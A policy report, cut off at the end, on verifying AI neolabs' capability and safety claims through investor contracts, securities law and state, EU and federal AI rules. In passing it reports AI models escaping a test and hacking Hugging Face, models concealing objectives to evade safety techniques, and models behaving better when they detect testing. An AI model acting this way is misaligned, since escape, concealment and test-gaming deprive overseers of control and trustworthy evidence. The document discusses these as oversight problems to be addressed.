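DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a more ambitious scheme for quantum computers. Companies in this field have published dates for useful machines for years, and outsiders have struggled to tell which dates are realistic. The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative asks whether any company can build, by 2033, a quantum computer whose results are worth more than it costs to run. It has three stages:

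| Stage | What the company has to do | Length | Maximum payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Describe a machine that could plausibly work | 6 months | $1 million |
| B | Show a detailed plan for building it, with the risks | 1 year | $15 million |
| C | Let government experts test its parts and, eventually, the machine | Several years | $300 million |

Experts from government laboratories and universities look for reasons why each company's plan won't work. The companies don't compete for a fixed number of places, so all or none of them could pass. About 18 entered Stage A in 2025. In November, DARPA announced that 11 of them, including IBM, IonQ and Quantinuum, had gone on to Stage B. Two others, Microsoft and PsiQuantum, had already reached the final phase of an earlier DARPA programme with the same aim. Stage B lasts a year, so the first decisions on Stage C should come around the end of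 2026.

DARPA does not publish its reasons for holding a company back, since the plans contain trade secrets. As a listed company, Rigetti had to tell its shareholders that it had not advanced with the first group, but a private company could have kept quiet. Passing Stage B is still evidence, because reviewers who had access to the details and owned no shares in the company looked for a fatal flaw and didn't find one. Nvidia also had access when it inspected SSI's research, but it was about to become a shareholder.

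### How AI labs compare

A typical neolab decides for itself what counts as progress, checks the result and chooses whether to tell anyone.

| | New drug | Fusion programme | Quantum programme | Neolab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the milestone | The company, subject to the regulator | The company and the Energy Department | DARPA | Usually the lab |
| Who verifies it | The regulator | The department's reviewers | Government experts | The lab, or an investor in private |
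| Can outsiders see a failure? | Usually | Sometimes | Mainly by a company's absence from the next stage | Rarely |
| Do the checks cover harm? | Yes, from Phase 1 | Not mainly | No | Only if the lab decides to |
| How long a step takes | Months to four years | Months to years | Six months to several years | Weeks to months |

Drug failures are visible partly because US law requires companies to register most trials after Phase 1 in a public database. Schuhmacher and colleagues note that companies fill in the entries themselves and nobody outside checks them. But if a company registers a trial with 320 patients and then never mentions it again, people notice. An AI lab can train a model, find that its new method doesn't work, and train another without anyone outside knowing that the first existed. If it tries ten methods and shows investors only the best result, they can't tell how much of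 that result was luck.

Drug trials are also the only one of these systems built to look for harm. Phase 1 starts with a few people, and a drug that works can still fail if it hurts too many of them. DARPA's experts check only whether a quantum computer will work, even though one that works well enough could break much of the encryption that protects banks and governments. If investors in neolabs copied the quantum programme and paid only for more capable models, they would waste less money, but labs would reach dangerous capabilities sooner, without anyone having checked for danger. A tranche contract for a neolab would need safety milestones as well.

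AI companies can test their claims faster than biotech companies can. A patient in rentosertib's Phase 3 trial has to take the drug for a year before the result counts. A lab with a new training method can compare it with the standard one on small models in a few weeks, and Mirendil trained a whole model in three and a half months. Biotech investors accept thin evidence at the start because better evidence takes years and costs tens of millions of dollars, but neolab investors often can't give that reason.

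AI labs have a better excuse, which is that they have no agreed endpoint. Doctors, regulators and competitors all accept forced vital capacity as a measure of lung disease, so a gain of 98.4 mL means the same thing whoever reports it. Investors have no single measure of whether an AI model is good. Labs report scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, but a benchmark can become too easy within a year or two, and its questions may have been in a model's training data. Labs also have different research goals. Matching a rival with a tenth of the data would be a major success for Flapping Airplanes, but it might not interest a lab trying to build a better robot. Safety is even harder to measure, because a developer wants to know how a model will behave in situations nobody has thought of.

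A lab and its investors can still agree on an endpoint for one project. The fusion programme has no common measure either, and Zap and Commonwealth had to meet quite different milestones. But investors can't combine such results across the industry to calculate a pass rate for a given stage, like the 29% found for drugs.

A one-off test is also less useful for an AI model than for a drug. A developer may update a model every few weeks, whereas a molecule stays the same after approval. Unlike a molecule, a model may also detect that it is being tested. The FDA approves a drug for particular diseases, while people use a general AI model for almost anything. Any AI version of Phase 3 would have to cover a small selection of those uses and run again after big changes to the model.

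Drug companies can publish more than AI labs because patents protect their drugs. Insilico could describe its molecule in a journal without letting competitors sell it. If an AI lab publishes a better training method, rivals may adopt it within months, and the lab would have trouble proving that they had. But the quantum programme shows that outside experts can examine a company's secrets without publishing them.

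The largest difference from drug development is that no US or European regulator has to give permission before a lab trains a model. The FDA can refuse a human trial and later refuse to let the company sell the drug, so a bad result has consequences even if the company wants to ignore it. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because its own managers decided to, and a lab with different managers could have released it.

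Copying the drug rules for AI would be a mistake. If every new model needed ten years of trials, the public would lose a great deal and gain little, because most models are harmless. AI rules would also have to apply at a different stage. Regulators can wait until just before a drug's first human trial, because a drug that nobody has taken can't hurt anyone. But an AI agent can break into a computer system or copy itself elsewhere while its developer is still training or testing it, so a check only before release would be too late to prevent that.

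## What the law requires a lab without a product to disclose

An AI lab without high revenue or a released model can spend billions of dollars and tell the public almost nothing. Labs don't need a regulator's permission to train a model. In the United States, a new AI lab that raises $1 billion from investors usually files one short public form, which has no questions about its technology. California, New York and the European Union have AI safety laws, but most of their requirements apply only once a lab earns a lot of revenue or releases a model.

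### Private placements and Form D

The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to register any sale of shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) unless an exemption applies. Registration means publishing audited accounts and a long description of the business. Neolabs avoid registration by selling shares in a private placement to a limited group of investors.

Most startups rely on an exemption called Rule 506(b), which sets no limit on how much they can raise. The company can't advertise the shares, but it can sell them to any number of accredited investors, such as large funds and people worth more than $1 million, not counting their home, and to at most 35 others. If every buyer is accredited, the company doesn't have to give them any particular document.

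In a 1953 case about the food company Ralston Purina, the Supreme Court explained that private placements are exempt from registration because investors who can "fend for themselves" don't need its protection, provided they have access to the kind of information registration would disclose. This makes sense when a venture firm can demand test results before it invests. In a crowded round, an investor who demands them may lose the deal, but the law still leaves the checking to investors.

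The SEC's *What is Form D?* says that a company must file Form D within 15 days of its first sale of securities, and that anyone can then read it online. The form names the company's executives and directors and gives the exemption used. The National Law Review lists other items, including the total offered, the amount sold so far, the number of investors and any proceeds that will go to the company's own executives. The form has a box for the company's revenue range, but the company can tick "decline to disclose".

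Form D doesn't require a company to disclose its valuation, its investors' names, its research plan or its risks. A Form D from Discovery Loop would help confirm how much money it had raised, but not that its staff are ten times as productive as other teams.

A company can avoid filing even this form by relying on the exemption in the Securities Act itself instead of Rule 506(b), though this gives it less legal certainty. A company that files late doesn't automatically lose its exemption, according to Securities Lawyer 101. European rules would similarly let AMI Labs sell shares to professional investors in the EU without publishing a prospectus.

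### When a safety statement is fraud

A private placement is exempt from registration but not from the rules against fraud. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 applies to any sale of shares, public or private. It forbids untrue statements about material facts and statements that mislead by omitting such facts. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

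A lab can usually stay silent without breaking the law. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. A lab that never mentions safety therefore takes little risk under the rule. A lab that announces five reassuring tests and hides a sixth that went badly takes much more risk, even though it has told investors more, so lawyers can reasonably advise a founder to say little or be vague.

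Courts treat four kinds of statement differently:

- A false statement of fact is the easiest to challenge, because someone can compare it with what happened.
- An opinion can mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if the speaker hides something about its basis that a listener would expect to know. The Supreme Court set out these tests in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a public offering, and lower courts have since applied them to Rule 10b-5.
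- A forecast isn't fraudulent just because it turns out wrong, but it can be if the speaker didn't believe it. The same goes for a promise that the speaker secretly never meant to keep.
- Vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, is so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it.

The three statements below are invented examples of what a lab might tell investors about safety.

| Statement | Kind | What could make it fraudulent |
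|---|---|---|
| "An outside evaluator tested our model for sabotage and found none." | Fact | No such test took place, or the evaluator did find sabotage |
| "We believe our method will keep future models under human control." | Opinion and forecast | The founder doesn't believe it, or is hiding experiments in which the method failed |
| "Safety comes first in everything we do." | Vague praise | Very little, unless the context gives it a more specific meaning |

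SSI's promise that its safety "always remains ahead" falls between the second and third examples. It is too vague to test, so an investor would struggle to prove it false in court. Replacing it with a list of thresholds and safeguards would give investors better information but also expose SSI to more lawsuits.

A general assurance of safety can be legally riskier for a company that already has evidence of a problem. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing said the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The SEC alleged that an internal review had already found a continuing safety problem. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the case, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. An AI lab that called its model safe just after a worrying internal test could face a similar case.

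Rule 10b-5 protects investors, not the people an unsafe model might harm. To sue under it, a private plaintiff must have bought or sold shares, and must show that the speaker lied knowingly or recklessly and that the plaintiff relied on the lie and lost money as a result. If a founder lies about safety and the share price triples, investors have no loss to claim. Some courts also reject claims from sophisticated investors who ignored obvious warning signs. The SEC can sue without proving that anyone relied on the statement or lost money, but it has to find out about the lie first, and a private lab publishes little that would help it do so.

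### The Nate case

Albert Saniger founded Nate, a shopping app that he said used AI to complete purchases on other companies' websites. In April 2025 the US Justice Department charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, each carrying a maximum sentence of 20 years. Prosecutors allege that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that people placed the orders by hand. Morris (2025) reports that the workers were in the Philippines and Romania. Nate later built bots for some orders but kept using manual teams.

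Saniger raised more than $40 million, partly because of what he told investors about the AI. There seem to be no reports of a plea, trial or sentence since he was charged, so the allegations remain unproven.

If the allegations against Saniger are true, he made a false claim about what his product was already doing. An investor could have checked it by picking 100 recent orders and asking for the computer records of how each was completed. An investor has no similar records to check when a founder claims that a future superintelligence will be safe.

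Other cases against private companies have also concerned plain facts. In 2024 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Ilit Raz, founder of Joonko, a recruitment startup that said it used AI. They alleged that she had invented customers and forged bank statements while raising at least $21 million. Joseph Sanberg, co-founder of Aspiration, a financial company rather than an AI business, pleaded guilty to wire fraud in October 2025. According to the Justice Department (2026), Aspiration had claimed $250 million in available cash when it had less than $1 million. There seems to have been no securities fraud case over a neolab's safety promises.

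### California's SB 53

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, deals with safety more directly. It took effect in January 2026 and covers "catastrophic risk", which includes a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

The law applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that a lab becomes a frontier developer when it has "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, so a lab can qualify without releasing anything. It is a *large* frontier developer if it also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

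A frontier developer of any size must:

- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, except ones made reasonably and in good faith;
- report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days;
- publish a short report on each new frontier model when it releases it;
- not punish employees who report serious dangers to the authorities.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, include their risk assessments in the reports on new models, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Only large developers face the act's fines, which go up to $1 million per violation.

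Suppose a lab has raised $8 billion but has no revenue and no released model. If its biggest training run used 5 × 10²⁵ operations, SB 53 doesn't apply to it. If the run used 2 × 10²⁶, the lab is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must report serious incidents and must not lie about catastrophic risk, but the state can't fine it under the act for violating either duty. It doesn't need a safety framework, and it doesn't have to publish a report until it releases the model.

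A well-funded neolab could afford to cross the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so reaching the threshold takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million, a small part of what SSI or Thinking Machines has raised. Mirendil's training run, which cost less than $10 million, was probably well below the threshold. SSI hasn't said how large its runs are, so outsiders can't tell whether it is a frontier developer.

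An investor's revenue doesn't usually count towards the $500 million threshold. The act includes affiliates' revenue, but an affiliate must control the lab, be controlled by it, or have the same controlling owner. Nvidia's minority stake in SSI therefore doesn't make SSI a large developer.

The revenue test spares small companies paperwork they can't afford, but revenue is a poor guide to what a neolab can afford. If writing and maintaining a safety framework cost $2 million a year, a lab with $8 billion would spend 0.025% of its money on it each year. The test also takes effect late, so a lab that starts selling in March and earns $2 billion by December doesn't become a large developer until January.

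GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the disclosures. This could work well for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have a lot to disclose, but the state will collect much less evidence from labs with no revenue.

SB 53 has another gap, because it counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the act did not cover the hack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which had opposed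 the law, then asked the state to strengthen it.

California is working on stricter rules. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026). In November, his office announced "next steps" towards mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). If the new standards keep the $500 million test, they will not cover most neolabs either.

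### New York's RAISE Act and the threat of a federal override

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it will require frontier developers to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents, with the heaviest duties on large developers. IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, notes that the act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The act uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as California.

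An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have covered well-funded neolabs. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold for a large developer at $100 million in computing spending. A lab with no revenue that had spent $150 million training frontier models would have had to write and follow a safety plan. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that lawmakers replaced this test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. They also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

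Companies that operate in both states benefit from having one definition. But the change removed the only trigger in either law based on a lab's spending, and a neolab spends heavily long before it has any revenue.

New York could still go further through regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to write and enforce rules under the act. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

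On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and SB 53 still seemed to be in force in November 2026, when California announced plans to build on it. A court or a new act of Congress could still block state AI laws, so a neolab deciding whether to prepare for the RAISE Act has to allow for that.

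### The EU AI Act

A lab's obligations under the EU AI Act depend mainly on whether it has released a model. The act's rules for general-purpose AI models apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, whether they charge for it or give it away. The rules took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. A 2025 proposal to delay parts of the act mainly concerned high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, not these rules.

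Under the EU AI Act, a company that places a general-purpose model on the market must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, follow a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the company must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

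The EU AI Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. SSI could train a model with 10²⁷ operations, use it only for its own research and not have to publish anything under the act. A company that plans to sell its model in Europe has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10²⁵ operations, which could happen before release. But the notice goes to officials, and a lab with no plans to sell in Europe doesn't have to send one.

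Thinking Machines and Reflection AI are in a different position because they released models that people in the EU can download. Developers of open models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless the model has systemic risk. AMI Labs is based in Paris, but it will have few obligations under these rules until it releases a general-purpose model.

| Law | Start | Trigger for basic duties | Trigger for heavier duties | A lab with billions in funding, no revenue and no release |
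|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, plus revenue above $500 million the year before | Incident reports and a ban on false risk statements, if its training run is large enough |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same, with a connection to New York | The same as in California | Basic duties at most, if its training run is large enough |
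| EU AI Act, model rules | August 2025 | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | The same, plus systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Almost nothing |

### Why computing is a weak trigger

Lawmakers based the threshold on computing power because a lab can estimate it before training starts, while nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. The threshold also easily exempts most university groups and small companies. But it works only if dangerous models need more computing power than harmless ones, an assumption that is becoming less reliable.

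Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post about the article, that this figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the threshold.

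Training one model with more than 10²⁶ operations would be enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53, and its revenue would make it a large one. But the law requires a report on a new model only if it is a frontier model, so on Kaplan's figures most of the Claude models released in 2026 would not need one. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway. A neolab with equally capable models might not be a frontier developer.

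Suppose researchers cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a rate invented for illustration. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3 × 10²⁵ next year and fall below even the EU's threshold in a little over two years. By then many more labs could afford to train it, and doing so would not by itself make any of them a frontier developer.

The threshold suits neolabs especially poorly because several of them are trying to make training more efficient. If Flapping Airplanes gets the same ability from a tenth of the computing, it will have made an important advance and will also be further below the threshold. A lab can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, which transfers some of the larger model's ability with much less computing.

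To address part of this problem, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. Lowering the compute threshold would help for a while, but it would also bring more harmless models under the law. Most neolabs would still be exempt from publishing a safety framework because of the revenue test.

### What Anthropic had to disclose to sell shares to the public

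Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement in June 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). It made the document public on October 26, and its shares began trading on November 19. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion.

The filing discloses much that neolabs keep private. On its first page, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and that a separate trust will elect most of the board. The public knows about Mira Murati's control of Thinking Machines only through press reports. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) worked out from the filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had committed roughly $800 billion to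 computing. For SSI, outsiders disagree about even the total raised.

Anthropic also had to describe the risks to its business. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, found that this description took up 93 of 335 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts its length at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public.

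*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several passages about safety that Anthropic wrote for investors. Anthropic said that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned models could undermine that work. It said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". It also warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

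Discovery Loop and Mirendil use AI agents for the same kind of work, so they may well face similar risks. Their investors may have received similar warnings in private, but neither company has to publish any.

Anthropic also faces more legal risk if its disclosures are wrong. Investors who buy in a public offering can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they investigated properly, which gives them a reason to check the company's claims. Courts have found that a company can mislead investors by saying a risk "could" occur when it already has.

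The SEC doesn't check whether the warnings are accurate. Anthropic's cover page states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Companies also have reason to list every risk they can think of, because a warning helps protect them if something goes wrong. The list shows investors what Anthropic considers possible, but not how likely it thinks each risk is or how its models did in tests.

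Critics of the filing mainly object that it plays down the danger and is written for investors rather than the public. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary business issues. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it contains little about the risks to everyone else. The second problem comes from the law, which requires companies to disclose what could make their shares a bad investment. A harm to the public belongs in the filing only if it could also hurt the company, for example through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers.

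A neolab can put off this kind of disclosure for years. If it doesn't list its shares, it must start reporting publicly only when it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders of record or 500 who are not accredited investors. Employees who received their shares as pay don't count. Discovery Loop already has more than 200 individual investors, unusually many for a seed round, and could add another thousand accredited investors without reaching the limit.

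## What investors and regulators could reasonably demand

Existing law lets a neolab with no revenue and no released model keep almost everything to itself. Investors could ask for more in their contracts, and legislators could require more of every lab. A demand on a lab is reasonable if it meets four conditions:

1. The lab already has the item or can produce it at its current stage.
2. The item bears on a real risk, so a bad answer would change what somebody does.
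3. Someone other than the lab can verify it.
4. Its cost and the secrets it exposes are in proportion to the lab's budget and the harm it might prevent.

The table applies these conditions to a lab raising its first $1 billion.

| Demand | Reasonable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that its future superintelligence will be safe | No | Nobody can produce it or check it |
| Test scores for a model it has not trained | No | They don't exist yet |
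| A statement that safety comes first | No | Every lab would sign it, and nobody could verify it |
| Publication of its training method | No | It gives away the lab's main asset and might help others build dangerous models |
| A written rule for stopping a training run | Yes | It takes a few weeks, reveals little research, and the lab's records show whether staff followed it |

What investors and regulators can reasonably demand depends on the lab. Suppose security checks, outside evaluators and the staff to deal with them cost $10 million over two years. That is 1% of a $1 billion round, but it would be absurd to demand the same of a startup with $5 million that trains small models to read invoices.

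### What to ask for and who should see it

When a lab is founded, investors can ask for a safety plan, security arrangements, a person responsible for safety, and conditions under which the lab would stop its research. The plan should list the dangerous abilities the research could produce and explain how staff would notice them. The security arrangements should cover who can copy the code and model weights and how the lab would detect unauthorized copying. An outside firm can test these arrangements by trying to break in.

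The responsible person needs the authority to stop a training run without asking the chief executive. A founder who controls the board could dismiss that person, and a contract can't fully prevent it. But the lab can promise to tell its investors within days if the person leaves or the founder overrules them. Listed companies in the US must make a similar disclosure when they change auditors, because a sudden change can signal trouble.

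Stop conditions should describe something staff can observe. For example, staff will pause if the model tries to reach a computer outside its test environment, and will restart only with the responsible person's signature. A reviewer can then check the logs for the event and look for the signature. A condition such as "We will pause if the model seems dangerous" is worse because it leaves the decision to judgement on the day.

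Before a large training run, the lab should set risk thresholds, which are test results that oblige it to add a safeguard or stop. The lab and its investors have to agree on what counts as large. A limit based only on computing would miss efficient labs, so they could count a run as large if it costs at least $20 million or is expected to improve on the lab's best model by an agreed amount.

The lab should also sign an agreement with an outside evaluator before the run. The agreement should give the evaluator several weeks with the model, access to a version that doesn't refuse requests, and a fee that doesn't depend on the findings. It should let the evaluator publish its conclusions even if the lab dislikes them.

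*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight begins too late if companies don't keep records as they work and nobody independent verifies them. A lab could keep such records without exposing its research. Before each large run, it would write down the purpose, the size and the thresholds, then compute a hash of the document, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single letter. It would give investors or a regulator only the code. If a dispute arose, the lab would produce the document, and anyone could check it against the code.

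Test results should be ready before the lab's own staff start using a model, not just before its release. Incident reports should cover stolen weights and models that act outside their permissions, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give developers 72 hours to report stolen weights or a loss of control over a model. Unlike California's law, it would require them to report a loss of control even if it injured nobody.

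Investors need enough information to decide whether to invest and on what terms. But many of them also own shares in competing labs, so they shouldn't receive research details they don't need. Investors may also prefer to keep bad news quiet, so a regulator should get full information about any harm to outsiders. The public needs enough information to tell whether the lab kept its promises.

| Item | Investors, in confidence | Regulator | Public |
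|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan and stop conditions | Everything | Everything | The stop conditions and a summary |
| Security arrangements | The outside tester's conclusions | Details on request | Who tested them and when |
| Responsible person | Name, powers and any dismissal | The same | Name and powers |
| Risk thresholds | Everything | Everything | Everything except what would help an attacker |
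| Evaluation agreement | Everything | Everything | The evaluator's name and right to publish |
| Test results | The evaluator's conclusions | Everything | A report without hazardous details |
| Incident reports | Prompt notice | Everything, within 72 hours | A summary once the lab has fixed the problem |

### A $1 billion round in three tranches

Suppose a lab wants $1 billion, at a pre-money valuation of $4 billion, for a training method that should need half the usual data. The investors agree to buy all their shares at the same price but pay in three tranches, each of which depends on a capability milestone and a safety milestone.

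| Tranche | Capability milestone | Safety milestone |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million at signing | An outside engineer reruns the lab's small experiment and gets the same result | The lab adopts stop conditions, names the responsible person and passes a security test |
| $300 million after about nine months | The method matches the standard one with half the data at three model sizes | The lab sets thresholds, signs an evaluator and shows in a surprise drill that staff can stop a run within an hour |
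| $500 million after about 18 months | A much larger model matches an agreed competitor with half the data | The evaluator finishes its tests and confirms a working safeguard for every threshold the model has crossed |

The investors end up with 20% of the lab if it meets every milestone, about 11% if they stop after the second tranche, and about 4.8% if they stop after the first.

If a lab misses a capability milestone, it might get three months to try again. If it still falls short, the investors can offer a lower price, agree on a new goal, or keep their shares and pay nothing more. Biotech investors handle failed trials in a similar way.

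A missed safety milestone is harder to handle if the method works. Suppose it works so well that the company's value triples before the last tranche. The investors could then buy shares worth $1.4 billion for $500 million. If they refused to pay because the company had failed a safety test, they would give up a $900 million gain, so they would be strongly tempted to waive the test.

If missing a milestone ends the deal, the founder might prefer to miss it, because at the tripled price the lab could raise the same $500 million from someone else by selling 3.6% of its shares instead of 10%.

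The contract can remove most of both temptations:

- The evaluator decides whether the lab has met the safety milestone, and a waiver takes effect only after the lab has published it.
- The investors keep the right to buy at the agreed price until the lab passes, so waiting costs them only time.
- Until the lab passes, it can't start its next large run or put the failed model to use, whoever offers to pay.

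The lab should still get part of the last tranche, perhaps $30 million, to pay its staff and fix the problem. Otherwise it may rush the fix or cut its safety team to save money.

### How a lab can game a milestone

In the second tranche, the lab has to show that its method works with half the data. Suppose the method is no better than the standard one, but each attempt has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the lab makes 20 attempts and reports only the best, it has a 64% chance of having a passing result to report. It could also train on the answers of a competitor's model and credit the saving in data to its own method.

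Safety milestones are at least as easy to game. Suppose a milestone requires a model's rate of compliance with harmful requests to be below 1%. The model complies with 40 of 500 difficult requests, a rate of 8%. If the lab adds 4,500 easy requests that the model always refuses, the rate falls to 0.8% and the lab passes, although the model hasn't changed.

"No safety incidents for six months" is a poor milestone because the lab can meet it by not looking for incidents. A better requirement is that the lab report every incident within 72 hours and fix it by an agreed date.

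An evaluator can make a safety test much harder for a lab to game by choosing the questions, keeping them secret, scoring difficult requests separately and counting every attempt in the lab's logs. These measures won't help much if the model recognises the test and behaves better during it. Investors should therefore let a lab that passes continue its work, but they shouldn't take the pass as proof that the model is safe.

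### Rules based on what a company spends

A founder with many offers can refuse all these terms and take money from investors who don't ask for them. A law could remove that option, but only for the labs it covers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want regulation to depend on the company, not on the model or its use. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to this year. They argue that companies change more slowly than models, so legislators would have to update the rule less often. Some dangers also come from the company itself, such as a lab letting a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm or quietly abolishing the committee meant to check its work.

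They also warn that a rule triggered by dangerous properties in a model would give labs a reason not to look for them. The duties they discuss range from disclosure, to having a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to oversight as strict as a nuclear plant's. They don't endorse a particular set.

A spending threshold suits neolabs because it doesn't depend on revenue, and because it covers planned spending, it can apply before the money is spent. SSI would probably meet the $1 billion threshold once it uses the computing it expects from Nvidia. Mirendil would meet it only if it planned to spend its entire November funding round within a year.

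A company could try to split its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already deal with this, and that it would be obvious in an industry with so few large developers. A draft statute by Ball treats two companies as affiliates if one holds 25% of the other's votes. It also defines research spending using standard accounting rules, so an ordinary accountant could check the figure.

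The July text of the FRONTIER Act also counts spending but adds a revenue test. A developer counts as "large" if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, over the previous three years, has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had revenue above $50 million. Only large developers would have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor each year and send the government regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

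| Invented lab | Ball and Ramakrishnan's example | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Spends $1.5 billion a year, trains above 10²⁶ operations, no revenue | Covered | Incident reports, and a report when it releases a model |
| The same lab after selling $60 million of services | Covered | Also a framework, yearly audits and risk summaries |
| Spends $300 million a year, trains efficiently below 10²⁶, no revenue | Not covered | Not covered |

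The revenue test makes little sense, because the lab in the first two rows is no more dangerous after the sale. In a statement from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, who introduced the bill, Representative Scott Franklin said tying coverage to research spending would spare startups. The $1 billion spending test would do that without the revenue test.

Neither rule covers the efficient lab in the last row. A lower spending threshold for the least demanding duties, such as naming a responsible person and writing stop conditions, would cover it. But the July text lets officials raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them.

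### Auditors and who chooses them

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors check the safety and security practices of leading AI companies. AVERI, a non-profit founded to promote such audits, led the work. The paper describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Some of its authors work for organisations that test or insure AI, and those organisations could gain business if audits were required.

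A neolab would need someone to judge whether its safety rules are adequate, as well as an audit of whether it follows them, since it could pass the audit by writing vague rules. Under the July FRONTIER Act, auditors would check large developers' compliance, but only developers with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion would need a licensed organisation to judge whether their safety measures were adequate. A young lab with untested rules needs that judgement more than an established lab does.

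Frontier developers may have to hire auditors anyway. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given them until December 31 to do so. Whether this affects a lab such as SSI depends on how "frontier developer" is defined.

Another proposal is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs under government supervision, like the one US stockbrokers have. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering one for AI. Its rules would bind every frontier developer, and developers could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. The industry would supply expertise that the government lacks, but the largest labs might write rules that suit themselves.

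### The 2026 federal bills

By early December 2026, three serious bills were before Congress, and Anthropic had circulated a draft of its own. None had become law.

| Proposal | Who tests or audits | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
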